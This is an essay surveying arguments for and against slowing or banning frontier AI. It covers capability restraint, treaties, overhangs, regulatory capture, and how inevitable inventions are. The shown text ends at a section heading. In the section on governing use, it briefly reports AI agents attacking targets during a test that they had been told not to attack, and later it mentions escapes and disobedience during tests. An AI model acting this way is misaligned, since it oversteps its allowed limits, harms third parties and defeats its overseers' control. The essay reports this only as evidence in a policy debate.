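The caps get harder to maintain as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the agency would have to halve its cap just as often to keep capabilities from increasing, and after four years the cap would be one sixty-fourth of its original size. Eventually it would apply to machines that ordinary businesses own. Aguirre concedes in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that rules based on computing power won't work forever, because it will be hard to use them to distinguish Tool AI from work that might produce something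 more dangerous.

### Miotti's case for a ban now

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Andrea Miotti argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning an accident or near miss that alerts people to a larger danger. Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, notes that leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies have all acknowledged a risk of extinction. He thinks the common-sense response is to prevent superintelligence outright.

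Waiting for a warning may be a mistake with superintelligence, because the first serious failure might not be small enough to learn from. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might also be less able to act by then. But acting early requires legislators to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. If they set the threshold too low, they forbid useful systems, and if they set it too high, the ban may come into force only after the danger has arrived.

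*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti's June 2026 article, opens with the claim that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true, but a government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see a large advantage in building it, so Miotti first has to persuade governments that the danger is real.

### Carlsmith on building the brakes

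Carlsmith writes about "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, so he argues that if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than competition allows, developers will fail unless something slows the competition. He thinks that people who accept that this could happen, but rule out restraint, are in effect planning to die if it does. They could answer that the effort is better spent on safety research, which might help in more situations. Carlsmith agrees that the two uses of effort should be compared, and he opposes dropping safety research to work only for a ban. But he thinks restraint is likely enough to succeed to deserve serious effort too.

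One company or country can restrain its AI development on its own. If it is ahead, it can slow down to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its competitors catch up. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, though the companies still racing remain dangerous.

Restraining every developer within one country is a more familiar problem. Carlsmith proposes that each developer give a government body outside the race a safety case, which is a structured argument that its next system is safe enough. He argues that a company whose project might kill everyone should have to make a case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

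The same arrangement would be harder between rival countries because inspections could expose secrets. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body might need to see how it worked. If some of the inspectors were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, Washington would assume that the methods would leak, perhaps into a hidden Chinese project. A treaty that stops everyone avoids this problem but has no way to let safe work resume. Carlsmith doesn't have a full solution, but he suggests that AI might eventually help with verification, and he warns against judging what is possible by today's politics. He takes an example from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. That shows how much effort governments can make against a threat they recognise, though an AI treaty would require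 rivals to cooperate rather than fight.

### What the calls of July 2026 asked for

On 16 July, more than 200 academics, Nobel laureates and others signed the Rome Declaration after a three-day meeting at the Vatican. Press accounts of it differ. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, opens with a proposed treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, while IPS (2026) emphasises human dignity and the danger of leaving AI to military or commercial interests. The signers also called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", which Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) quotes and paraphrases as a call to slow AI down. The declaration's wording is milder than the paraphrase, because enabling a slowdown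 may mean only making one possible.

The signers also drew on nuclear history, as a warning rather than as evidence that regulation works. In the preamble to the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), they write that the world had a chance to avoid permanent fear when nuclear weapons were new, and failed to take it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement published on 28 July, asks for the tools to slow AI development but does not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

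The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI researcher thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague opposed stopping. By an early count he reproduces, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement.

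Soares thought it far too soft. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. The comparison works for the size of the risk, but a bridge has an owner who can close it. Nobody can yet stop AI development worldwide, which is why the employees were asking for tools.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

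*We Must Act Now*, a letter of 13 July, was signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. They want research on AI's economic effects and new policies to help AI complement human workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), but the letter does not call for a slowdown or a pause. Like people who want to slow AI, one organiser, the economist Anton Korinek, thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt to it, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers. The letter proposes preparing faster, which is at least as consistent with building and regulating AI as with slowing it.

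### If the careful stop and the reckless continue

A country that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and the least careful of them might then build the dangerous system first. Carlsmith concedes that democracies could lose some or all of their lead over authoritarian states by holding back, and he criticises other safety advocates for being unwilling to admit it. His main answer is an agreement that binds the rivals as well.

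Even if every known developer stops, somebody might cheat. Suppose a hidden project has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If better algorithms halve the computing power it needs every eight months, it would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. With a hundredth of the leader's computing power, it would take about four and a half years. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to fourteen months. At five months, the larger hidden project would catch up in less than a year and a half. AI that automates research could speed up progress further, but a shortage of chips for experiments would slow it down.

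Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that preventing it for decades would be much harder. Even a few years would be longer than the one or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

### If computing power piles up

During a pause, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use the new chips and algorithms all at once, and AI might advance further in a few months than it normally does in years. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang, and Carlsmith lists it among the ways restraint could do harm.

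Unless the pause itself speeds up chips and algorithms, however, AI after the jump will be no more advanced than it would have been on the same date without a pause. In practice it should be less advanced, because investors have less reason to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use for the largest projects. But people lose the chance to adapt to the models that the jump skips and to learn from them. A three-year pause that ended in a jump would therefore be a mistake if researchers would have learned more about safety from those models than from three extra years with the older ones.

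A gradual restart would also help. Carlsmith wants standards that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which the race resumes as before. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof thinks that a plain pause may add time at the wrong stage. The essay proposes adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI research and a tax on deploying more capable systems, to extend the period when extra time matters most.

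### If the benefits come later

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it means more people die of them. Carlsmith roughly estimates when a delay would still be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, a year's delay would be worth it for people alive today as long as it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the threshold is nearer 0.1 points, which is his estimate of the yearly risk that some other catastrophe ends civilisation's prospects.

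Whether a year of research can achieve that depends partly on how large the risk is. Fortune notes that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay has to remove about a thirteenth of it to pass the stricter test, and if it is 5 per cent, about a seventh. Reductions of that size seem plausible in the first year or two, when researchers can deal with the easiest problems, but less so in the tenth.

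Bostrom has made a similar calculation with a yearly risk of death of 2.5 per cent, assuming that the average person has forty years left. He finds that people alive now would generally gain from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 per cent is too high and that Bostrom's focus on present people leaves out future generations, but he accepts the basic reasoning. This reasoning counts against the 2025 call for a ban, because a scientific consensus might take decades to form, long after further delay had begun to do more harm than good.

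Aguirre hopes to limit AI development while keeping most of its benefits. Keep The Future Human argues that tool AI would still be an enormous industry under caps that prevented superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that narrower or less autonomous systems could do a great deal, but expects people to give up more of AI's benefits than Aguirre suggests.

### If enforcement needs intrusive powers

Inspectors can look for large data centres, but checking that nobody anywhere is improving algorithms is much harder, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure of it would itself be frightening. He worries even more about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them, but no neutral international body has that kind of authority. Governments might therefore merge their AI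 work into a single project, or one country might use military supremacy to impose the rules on everyone else.

Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a few companies or in the state that wins the race, and a slowdown would give people time to build checks against it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. Governments could also control only chips and accept that some research on algorithms will continue. That would make a pause shorter but much less intrusive. It wouldn't work for a permanent ban, because better algorithms would eventually let small, hidden projects do what only the largest data centres can do now.

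## The case against strict regulation of AI

Most opponents of strict AI regulation accept that laws against fraud, hacking and defective products cover AI. They object to licences, approval before release and limits on development. Opponents have at least five different reasons, some of which conflict.

### Restrictions hand the lead to others

If advanced AI is inevitable, a country that restricts it may only ensure that other countries build it first. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites are in place, whoever is working on it. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium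 in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Mechanize's founders conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They favour hastening it because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, applies similar reasoning to countries. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he says that American rules could slow AI in the United States but not in China. Nicholas Woode-Smith argues in Rational Standard's *AI is Inevitable* that a Western ban on military AI would cripple only the West, since Russia and China might pretend to comply. Schneier writes in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that companies and investors have used the same argument to lobby against American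 state laws, saying that a patchwork of rules would make the United States lose its race with China.

The argument that strict rules would cripple the AI industry but could not slow AI seems inconsistent, because rules that crippled the industry would also slow AI. Its defenders can reply that a national rule slows AI only in the country that adopts it. This makes the argument consistent, but it then counts only against costly rules that a country imposes on its own companies without an agreement with its rivals, and only if a rival is close behind.

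Simultaneous inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that governments can't stop a technology, because governments were not trying to stop aluminium or the telephone. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and many supporters of restraint want only a delay of a few years. Barnett and colleagues' case for hurrying also depends on full automation turning out well. Keller, who also leans towards technological determinism, points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that they give this claim a paragraph and a half and no evidence. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that they ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

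The case against strict regulation would weaken if the United States and China agreed on a limit and inspectors found both keeping to it for several years, or if a country with strict rules stayed at the frontier of AI. It would be stronger if one country slowed down and a rival overtook it within months.

### Nuclear power as a warning

OpenAI's former safety lead wants companies to release frontier models only with the kind of "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" used at nuclear plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that would repeat a disaster. He blames the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before people may use it. He said in a 2023 talk that the principle had not worked well even for nuclear power, the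 technology it was invented for (Benzinga, *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*). Cochrane says that "vague fears" shut nuclear power off for a generation, and blames this for climate change and expensive electricity.

Regulators are likely to be too cautious. The public blames a regulator for an accident at a nuclear plant it approved, but if it rejects a plant, hardly anyone blames it for the deaths from coal smoke that the plant would have prevented. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, because nobody can identify the patients who would have been saved if a medical model had been released sooner.

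Delay could also cost AI companies more than it cost reactor builders, because models go out of date quickly. Cochrane puts a model's half-life at about six months. If the revenue a finished model can earn halves every six months, whether or not its developer has released it, waiting two weeks for approval would cost about 5 per cent of its lifetime revenue, three months 29 per cent and six months half. The loss would be smaller if competitors had to wait too, since a model ages mainly because better ones replace it. This is a serious objection to long reviews of each model, but not to a two-week test.

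The history is less simple than Andreessen suggests. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, finds seven reasons nuclear plants cost more to build than gas plants, and federal licensing is only one of them. Vernon, in *What Would You Do?*, notes that a nuclear plant has twenty times as many employees as a gas plant of the same size, partly because of the regulator but also because reactors are very complicated and accidents can be very costly. If public fear did much to hold back nuclear power, an AI company that wants to avoid the same fate should worry at least as much about causing an early disaster as about the regulator.

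This argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is unstoppable. Barnett and colleagues think that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants did nearly the same job, whereas AI has no such substitute. If they are right, the kind of rules that crippled the nuclear industry would not do the same to AI.

The United States is now running a rough test of whether regulation held back nuclear power. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is under pressure to approve reactors faster with fewer staff. If new reactors become much cheaper as a result, the regulator was probably a major obstacle. If they stay expensive, that would point to other causes. But the results will take years, and AI companies will keep developing their systems in the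 meantime.

### Governing use instead of development

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the inevitability claim and strict licensing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting organisations to use them. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Because benefits and harms come mainly from use, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should regulate use and will usually have time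 to do so.

They also argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model for a persuasive email, as might an honest marketing department. A model that complies will help the criminal, but refusing would also frustrate the marketers. Email filters and safer browsers can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. Arkoudas similarly argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that no sensible government puts all software under one law, though software that controls a reactor has to meet the nuclear industry's rules. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* criticises a 2026 executive order for holding a tool that summarises meeting notes to the same standard as one that tries to predict crime.

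Rules on how AI is used can still be strict. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the caution of self-driving car companies partly to the threat of losing a licence, and note that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. They object to licences for building or distributing powerful models, which they class as "nonproliferation" measures along with export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to become more intrusive over time. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction has few other protections.

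*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets a higher bar for government action that responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people who report software flaws, and help hospitals and schools defend their networks. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and these tools became a core part of cyberdefence.

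Rules on use come too late, however, if the harm happens during development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an unreliable system to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, before any customer had trusted them with a job. Honigsbaum writes in *Regulate or die!* (2026) that they attacked targets they had been told not to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them. Those defences would help less against a system that could defeat them, and a company can use such a system internally for months before selling it. A law could count training and internal research as uses, but it would then be regulating development.

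The slow pace of adoption also makes resilience harder. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to change. A hospital that needs to replace old software has to wait for that change. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience and are bad at the ordinary policymaking it needs. If so, even a few months' warning is valuable, and they accept that testing models before release could provide it. In practice, their position is fairly close to that of people who want light rules on frontier developers.

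oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks that the important question is how far AI will change what it means to be human. Fisher and Severini see debates about AI's future as disagreements about the history of technology more than about AI itself. Still, some evidence could change minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they would watch for very rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and their case against restricting cyber capabilities depends on defenders keeping the advantage. A serious accident inside a laboratory that no outside defence could have contained should move them too. Several years of much more capable models without a rise in serious damage should move their critics.

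### Licences as a gift to the largest companies

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted in 2018 that rules are easier for a large company to follow than for a small one getting started. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) cites the remark as a warning about AI. A rule that costs $20 million to meet would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Cochrane adds that AI companies have spent enormous sums on models that rivals can soon match, so they have a strong reason to want rules that keep rivals out. When a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, economists call it regulatory capture. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cites this risk as a reason to protect start-ups, or "little tech", in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The firm invests in start-ups,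 so it too has an interest in the rules.

Concentrating AI development in a few companies can also make AI less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a world that relies on a few models to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread through huge numbers of them. If only a few companies are allowed to build the best models, only their researchers will have the access needed to study them fully.

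Licences would also give governments more power. Cochrane expects that a regulator who had to approve a chatbot would start by asking it who won the 2020 election, much as China's government controls what models say about Tiananmen Square. Kapoor and Narayanan are worried that the US government has already exerted control over an AI company by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) draws a different lesson from regulatory capture. It argues that governments should regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators can also exempt small companies by applying rules only above a threshold of training compute, as Amodei proposes. This protects most start-ups, but not those that must cross the threshold to compete at the frontier.

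Even without licences, large companies can limit competition in AI. Ali notes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and can favour some AI developers over others. He would borrow from railway regulation by requiring companies to treat customers equally and, if necessary, breaking up those that own several stages of production.

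Censorship is harder to prevent. A law can limit the regulator to specific tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and let companies appeal to a court. But these limits work only if the government respects them, and people who distrust their government have reason to want it to hold fewer powers.

Licensing would begin to look like a barrier to entry if fewer new frontier developers appeared after it took effect, especially if they kept appearing in countries without it. If challengers kept crossing the licensing threshold and winning customers, people who fear regulatory capture would have less reason to worry.

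### Extinction warnings as a panic

In September 2026, as AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Michael Lind argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some modifications, could deal with any threat from AI. He thinks supporters of a comprehensive AI law mistake a tool with many separate applications for one technology. He finds it telling that President Trump and Lina Khan, a tough antitrust enforcer under President Biden, both look to existing law. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* spells out the comparison with Covid, arguing that when governments act to prevent a catastrophe, they can present their failures as necessities and use secrecy to avoid correction.

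Other writers place fears about AI in a long line of false alarms. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use the word "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists predictions of mass famine and overpopulation that did not come true. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that talk of extinction hides more realistic dangers, such as economic upheaval. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for such talk.

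Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Khan wrote that law enforcers should pursue "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which is not a claim that existing laws are enough. CSIS contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with 7 million deaths from Covid, but that is roughly the officially reported number. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much more accurate than a prediction of no pandemic would have been. Past predictions of extinction are also weak evidence, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. And although the industry has helped to spread the story, Hinton left Google to warn people more freely.

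Bregman (2026) writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he used to believe critics who called AI a con, but that they kept being wrong, while the people now warning of catastrophe had been right about AI for a decade. That record is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI's abilities seriously. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can correctly predict how capable AI will become and still be wrong about what it will do.

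Cochrane asks supporters of regulation to first identify a market failure. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* doubts that there is one, because a rogue chatbot would destroy the company that built it. But a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the possible loss falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, which is a standard reason to regulate.

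Narayanan and Kapoor object that catastrophic loss of control is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the doubt. They also think that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But unlike the asteroid, AI may become more dangerous while researchers study it, because companies are building more powerful systems in the meantime. The people exposed to that danger have not agreed to it either.

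The Covid comparison is most useful as advice about how to regulate. Emergency powers should expire, and someone outside the government should check whether they work. Lind and others who rely on existing laws should change their minds if AI causes serious harm that those laws can neither prevent nor punish. People who fear extinction should worry less if models grow much more capable for several years while escapes and disobedience during tests become rarer, provided outside investigators have full access to the records.

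## Whether everything that can be built gets built

The telephone and modern aluminium smelting were each invented by two people at almost the same time. If most inventions were like this, no inventor could prevent one by refusing to make it. That would be good evidence for step 1 of the argument, that people will engineer whatever they can. The evidence against step 1 comes from technologies that somebody could have built, and had reason to want, but did not build.

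### Inventions with more than one inventor

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The usual explanation is that inventors combine what already exists. For example, at least four people thought of the electric tram once there were rails, motors and crowded cities.

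Some entries on the list are less impressive. It credits the basic principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer who worked about 1,800 years later and had read Archimedes. It credits the laws of heredity to Gregor Mendel in 1865 and to botanists who rediscovered them in 1900. A gap of 35 years is good evidence that a discovery would have come eventually, but not that it would have come soon.

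The American sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He pointed out that nobody knows how many investigators are enough, because historians can name the people who made a discovery but usually can't count the others who tried and failed. He was writing partly against officials who wanted to stop paying for duplicate research. If they funded only one or two scientists to work on a problem, he warned, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. A government that wanted to delay a discovery could deliberately limit funding in the same way.

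In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched about 40 million journal articles for discoveries that were made more than once. They scored a paper highly if later researchers cited it but no longer cited the older work it built on, which suggests that the paper had replaced that work. They treated several important papers as versions of one breakthrough if each had replaced the same predecessor. Among 12,564 such papers, breakthroughs tended to come in groups, a few of them very large. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, though funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

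Their method probably counts too many papers as independent versions of the same discovery. Two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and one team may have learned from the other. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements to build their model.

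A list of cases, however long, also doesn't show how often discoveries are duplicated. Ogburn and Thomas were looking for duplicates, so they did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Their 148 cases would be about half of all important discoveries if people had made 300 by 1922, but less than 1% if they had made 100,000. Better search methods don't solve this problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds likely duplicates from the way later papers cite them. A manual check of 80 highly cited candidates confirmed 64. That is a good result for the algorithm, but it doesn't show how often scientists duplicate each other's work.

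### How often it happens

To estimate the rate of independent discovery, researchers have to start from all the work in a field and count the duplicates. Matt Clancy collects several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?* The earliest is a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. This had happened to 63 per cent of them, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of someone else publishing first was about 2.5 per cent per project.

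The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and send each finished structure to a shared databank. The databank usually keeps a structure confidential until the team publishes it, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had solved closely related proteins without knowing about each other. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, another group found that 5.6 per cent of lasting new technical terms first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate, because the same author may have written both papers.

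The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something instead of the first to apply, so the patent office had to decide between rival claims. It made 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, so at most about 0.02 per cent led to such a decision. Some duplicates presumably never led to a decision because inventors gave up when they saw somebody had got there first.

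These rates are for ordinary work, but Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only major inventions. Potter took about 190 from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for other people who had worked on it. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, somebody else had independently succeeded or come close. Including serious attempts that failed and workable descriptions that nobody built raised the total to 105, or 55 per cent. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

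Potter tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock patented a way of vulcanising rubber in England, but he apparently started work only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, so Potter doesn't count him. Other cases were harder to judge, and Potter admits that he has probably made mistakes. He found no second effort for 85 of the inventions. Some of those records may be incomplete, but the result falls well short of showing that every major invention would have been made by someone else.

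### What the rates imply

Suppose one scientist gives up on a discovery. If the chance that somebody else makes it in any given year is *p*, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20. Clancy uses this formula to estimate roughly, from the rates of duplication, how long the world would wait for the discovery. The table gives his results for 2, 3 and 10 per cent, along with a very low and a very high rate for comparison. The last column shows how long it takes to reach an even chance that somebody has made the discovery.

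| Yearly chance that somebody else succeeds | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Wait until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6½ years |
| 50% | one in a million | 1 year |

At the rates that Hagstrom and Hill and Stein found, a typical discovery would more likely than not remain unmade for two decades if the person working on it stopped. If the 2 or 3 per cent risk of someone else making the discovery covers a two-year project, the risk per year is half as large, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years rises to 74 to 82 per cent.

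The history of divided scientific communities loosely fits this picture. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides could hardly read each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers diverged more each year. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for much of the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem that no American he asked could solve. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems.

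But a typical discovery is a poor guide to an important one, because people compete for results they expect to matter. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams solved independently also earned more citations, 26 in five years against 17. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that the yearly chance is 10 per cent for an important discovery, which lowers the chance of a 20-year wait to 12 per cent. He concludes that most papers and patents have no backup, while the most important ideas often do. Important ideas are less likely to have one when people recognise their importance only afterwards.

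AI has been both neglected and heavily pursued. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, mentions that early neural networks may have lost decades because money and hardware went to other approaches. If so, the timing of today's AI depended heavily on what a few funders and chip designers happened to favour. Now hardly anything attracts more effort. If one frontier company stopped, and there was a 90 per cent chance each year that at least one rival would reach the level it would have reached, the chance that none had done so after two years would be 1 per cent. The evidence on independent discovery therefore supports inevitability much better for AI than for most inventions, provided that inevitability means that no single company's restraint would matter.

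The calculation is much weaker evidence about what would happen if governments made every company stop, because it holds *p*, the yearly chance, constant. If a treaty cut that chance from 50 to 10 per cent, it would take about six and a half years to reach even odds, instead of one.

Potter has also asked how long it took people to invent things once they became possible. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he used Claude to look at a wide range of inventions and found that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight needed a light, strong engine, which existed from about 1880, so somebody might have flown in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. That delay of about 15 years is short on the scale of history, but it is longer than almost anyone who wants to slow AI is asking for.

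Potter's studies also have a limitation that was hard to avoid, because a list of major inventions includes only things that somebody invented. Such a list can show that people usually build successful technologies soon after they become possible, but it leaves out any technology that people could have built and never did. That leaves open how much policy can do. Clancy writes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can greatly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones probably turn up eventually in some form.

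### The atomic bomb without the war

The discovery that made the atomic bomb possible was very likely to come soon, but the project to build the bomb was not. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Within about four months, separate teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases extra neutrons, which make a chain reaction possible. If any one of these teams had stopped, another would probably have published the same result within a year or two.

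Building a bomb was much harder. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak, and most of the money went to factories for enriching uranium and producing plutonium. Nobody knew in advance that it would work. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the American government at first granted only $6,000 for materials. It committed to the full project only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, when much of the world was already at war.

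The historian Philip Zelikow doubts that anyone would have built the bomb as early as 1945 without the Second World War. That seems right, because a peacetime government would have had to spend a fortune on a weapon that might not work. It is harder to say how much later the bomb would have come. Engineers would probably have built reactors for power or research, and reactors produce plutonium, so a bomb would gradually have become cheaper and less risky to attempt. Another rivalry between great powers could then have given a government a reason to build one. A delay of ten or twenty years seems plausible, but it is hard to imagine that nobody would have built a bomb by 2026.

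The bombs that other countries built soon afterwards are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained. Like Hancock's rubber, it would not count as an independent invention by Potter's standards. By 1945 every government also knew that a bomb would work, which removed the biggest reason not to pay for one. The first country to build a technology can therefore lead others to build it sooner.

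Unlike the physicists of 1939, AI developers don't need a war to fund their work. They can sell each model and use its success to raise money for the next. Development can begin without a single large government decision, so a government that wants to delay it has to intervene.

### Maas's list of paths not taken

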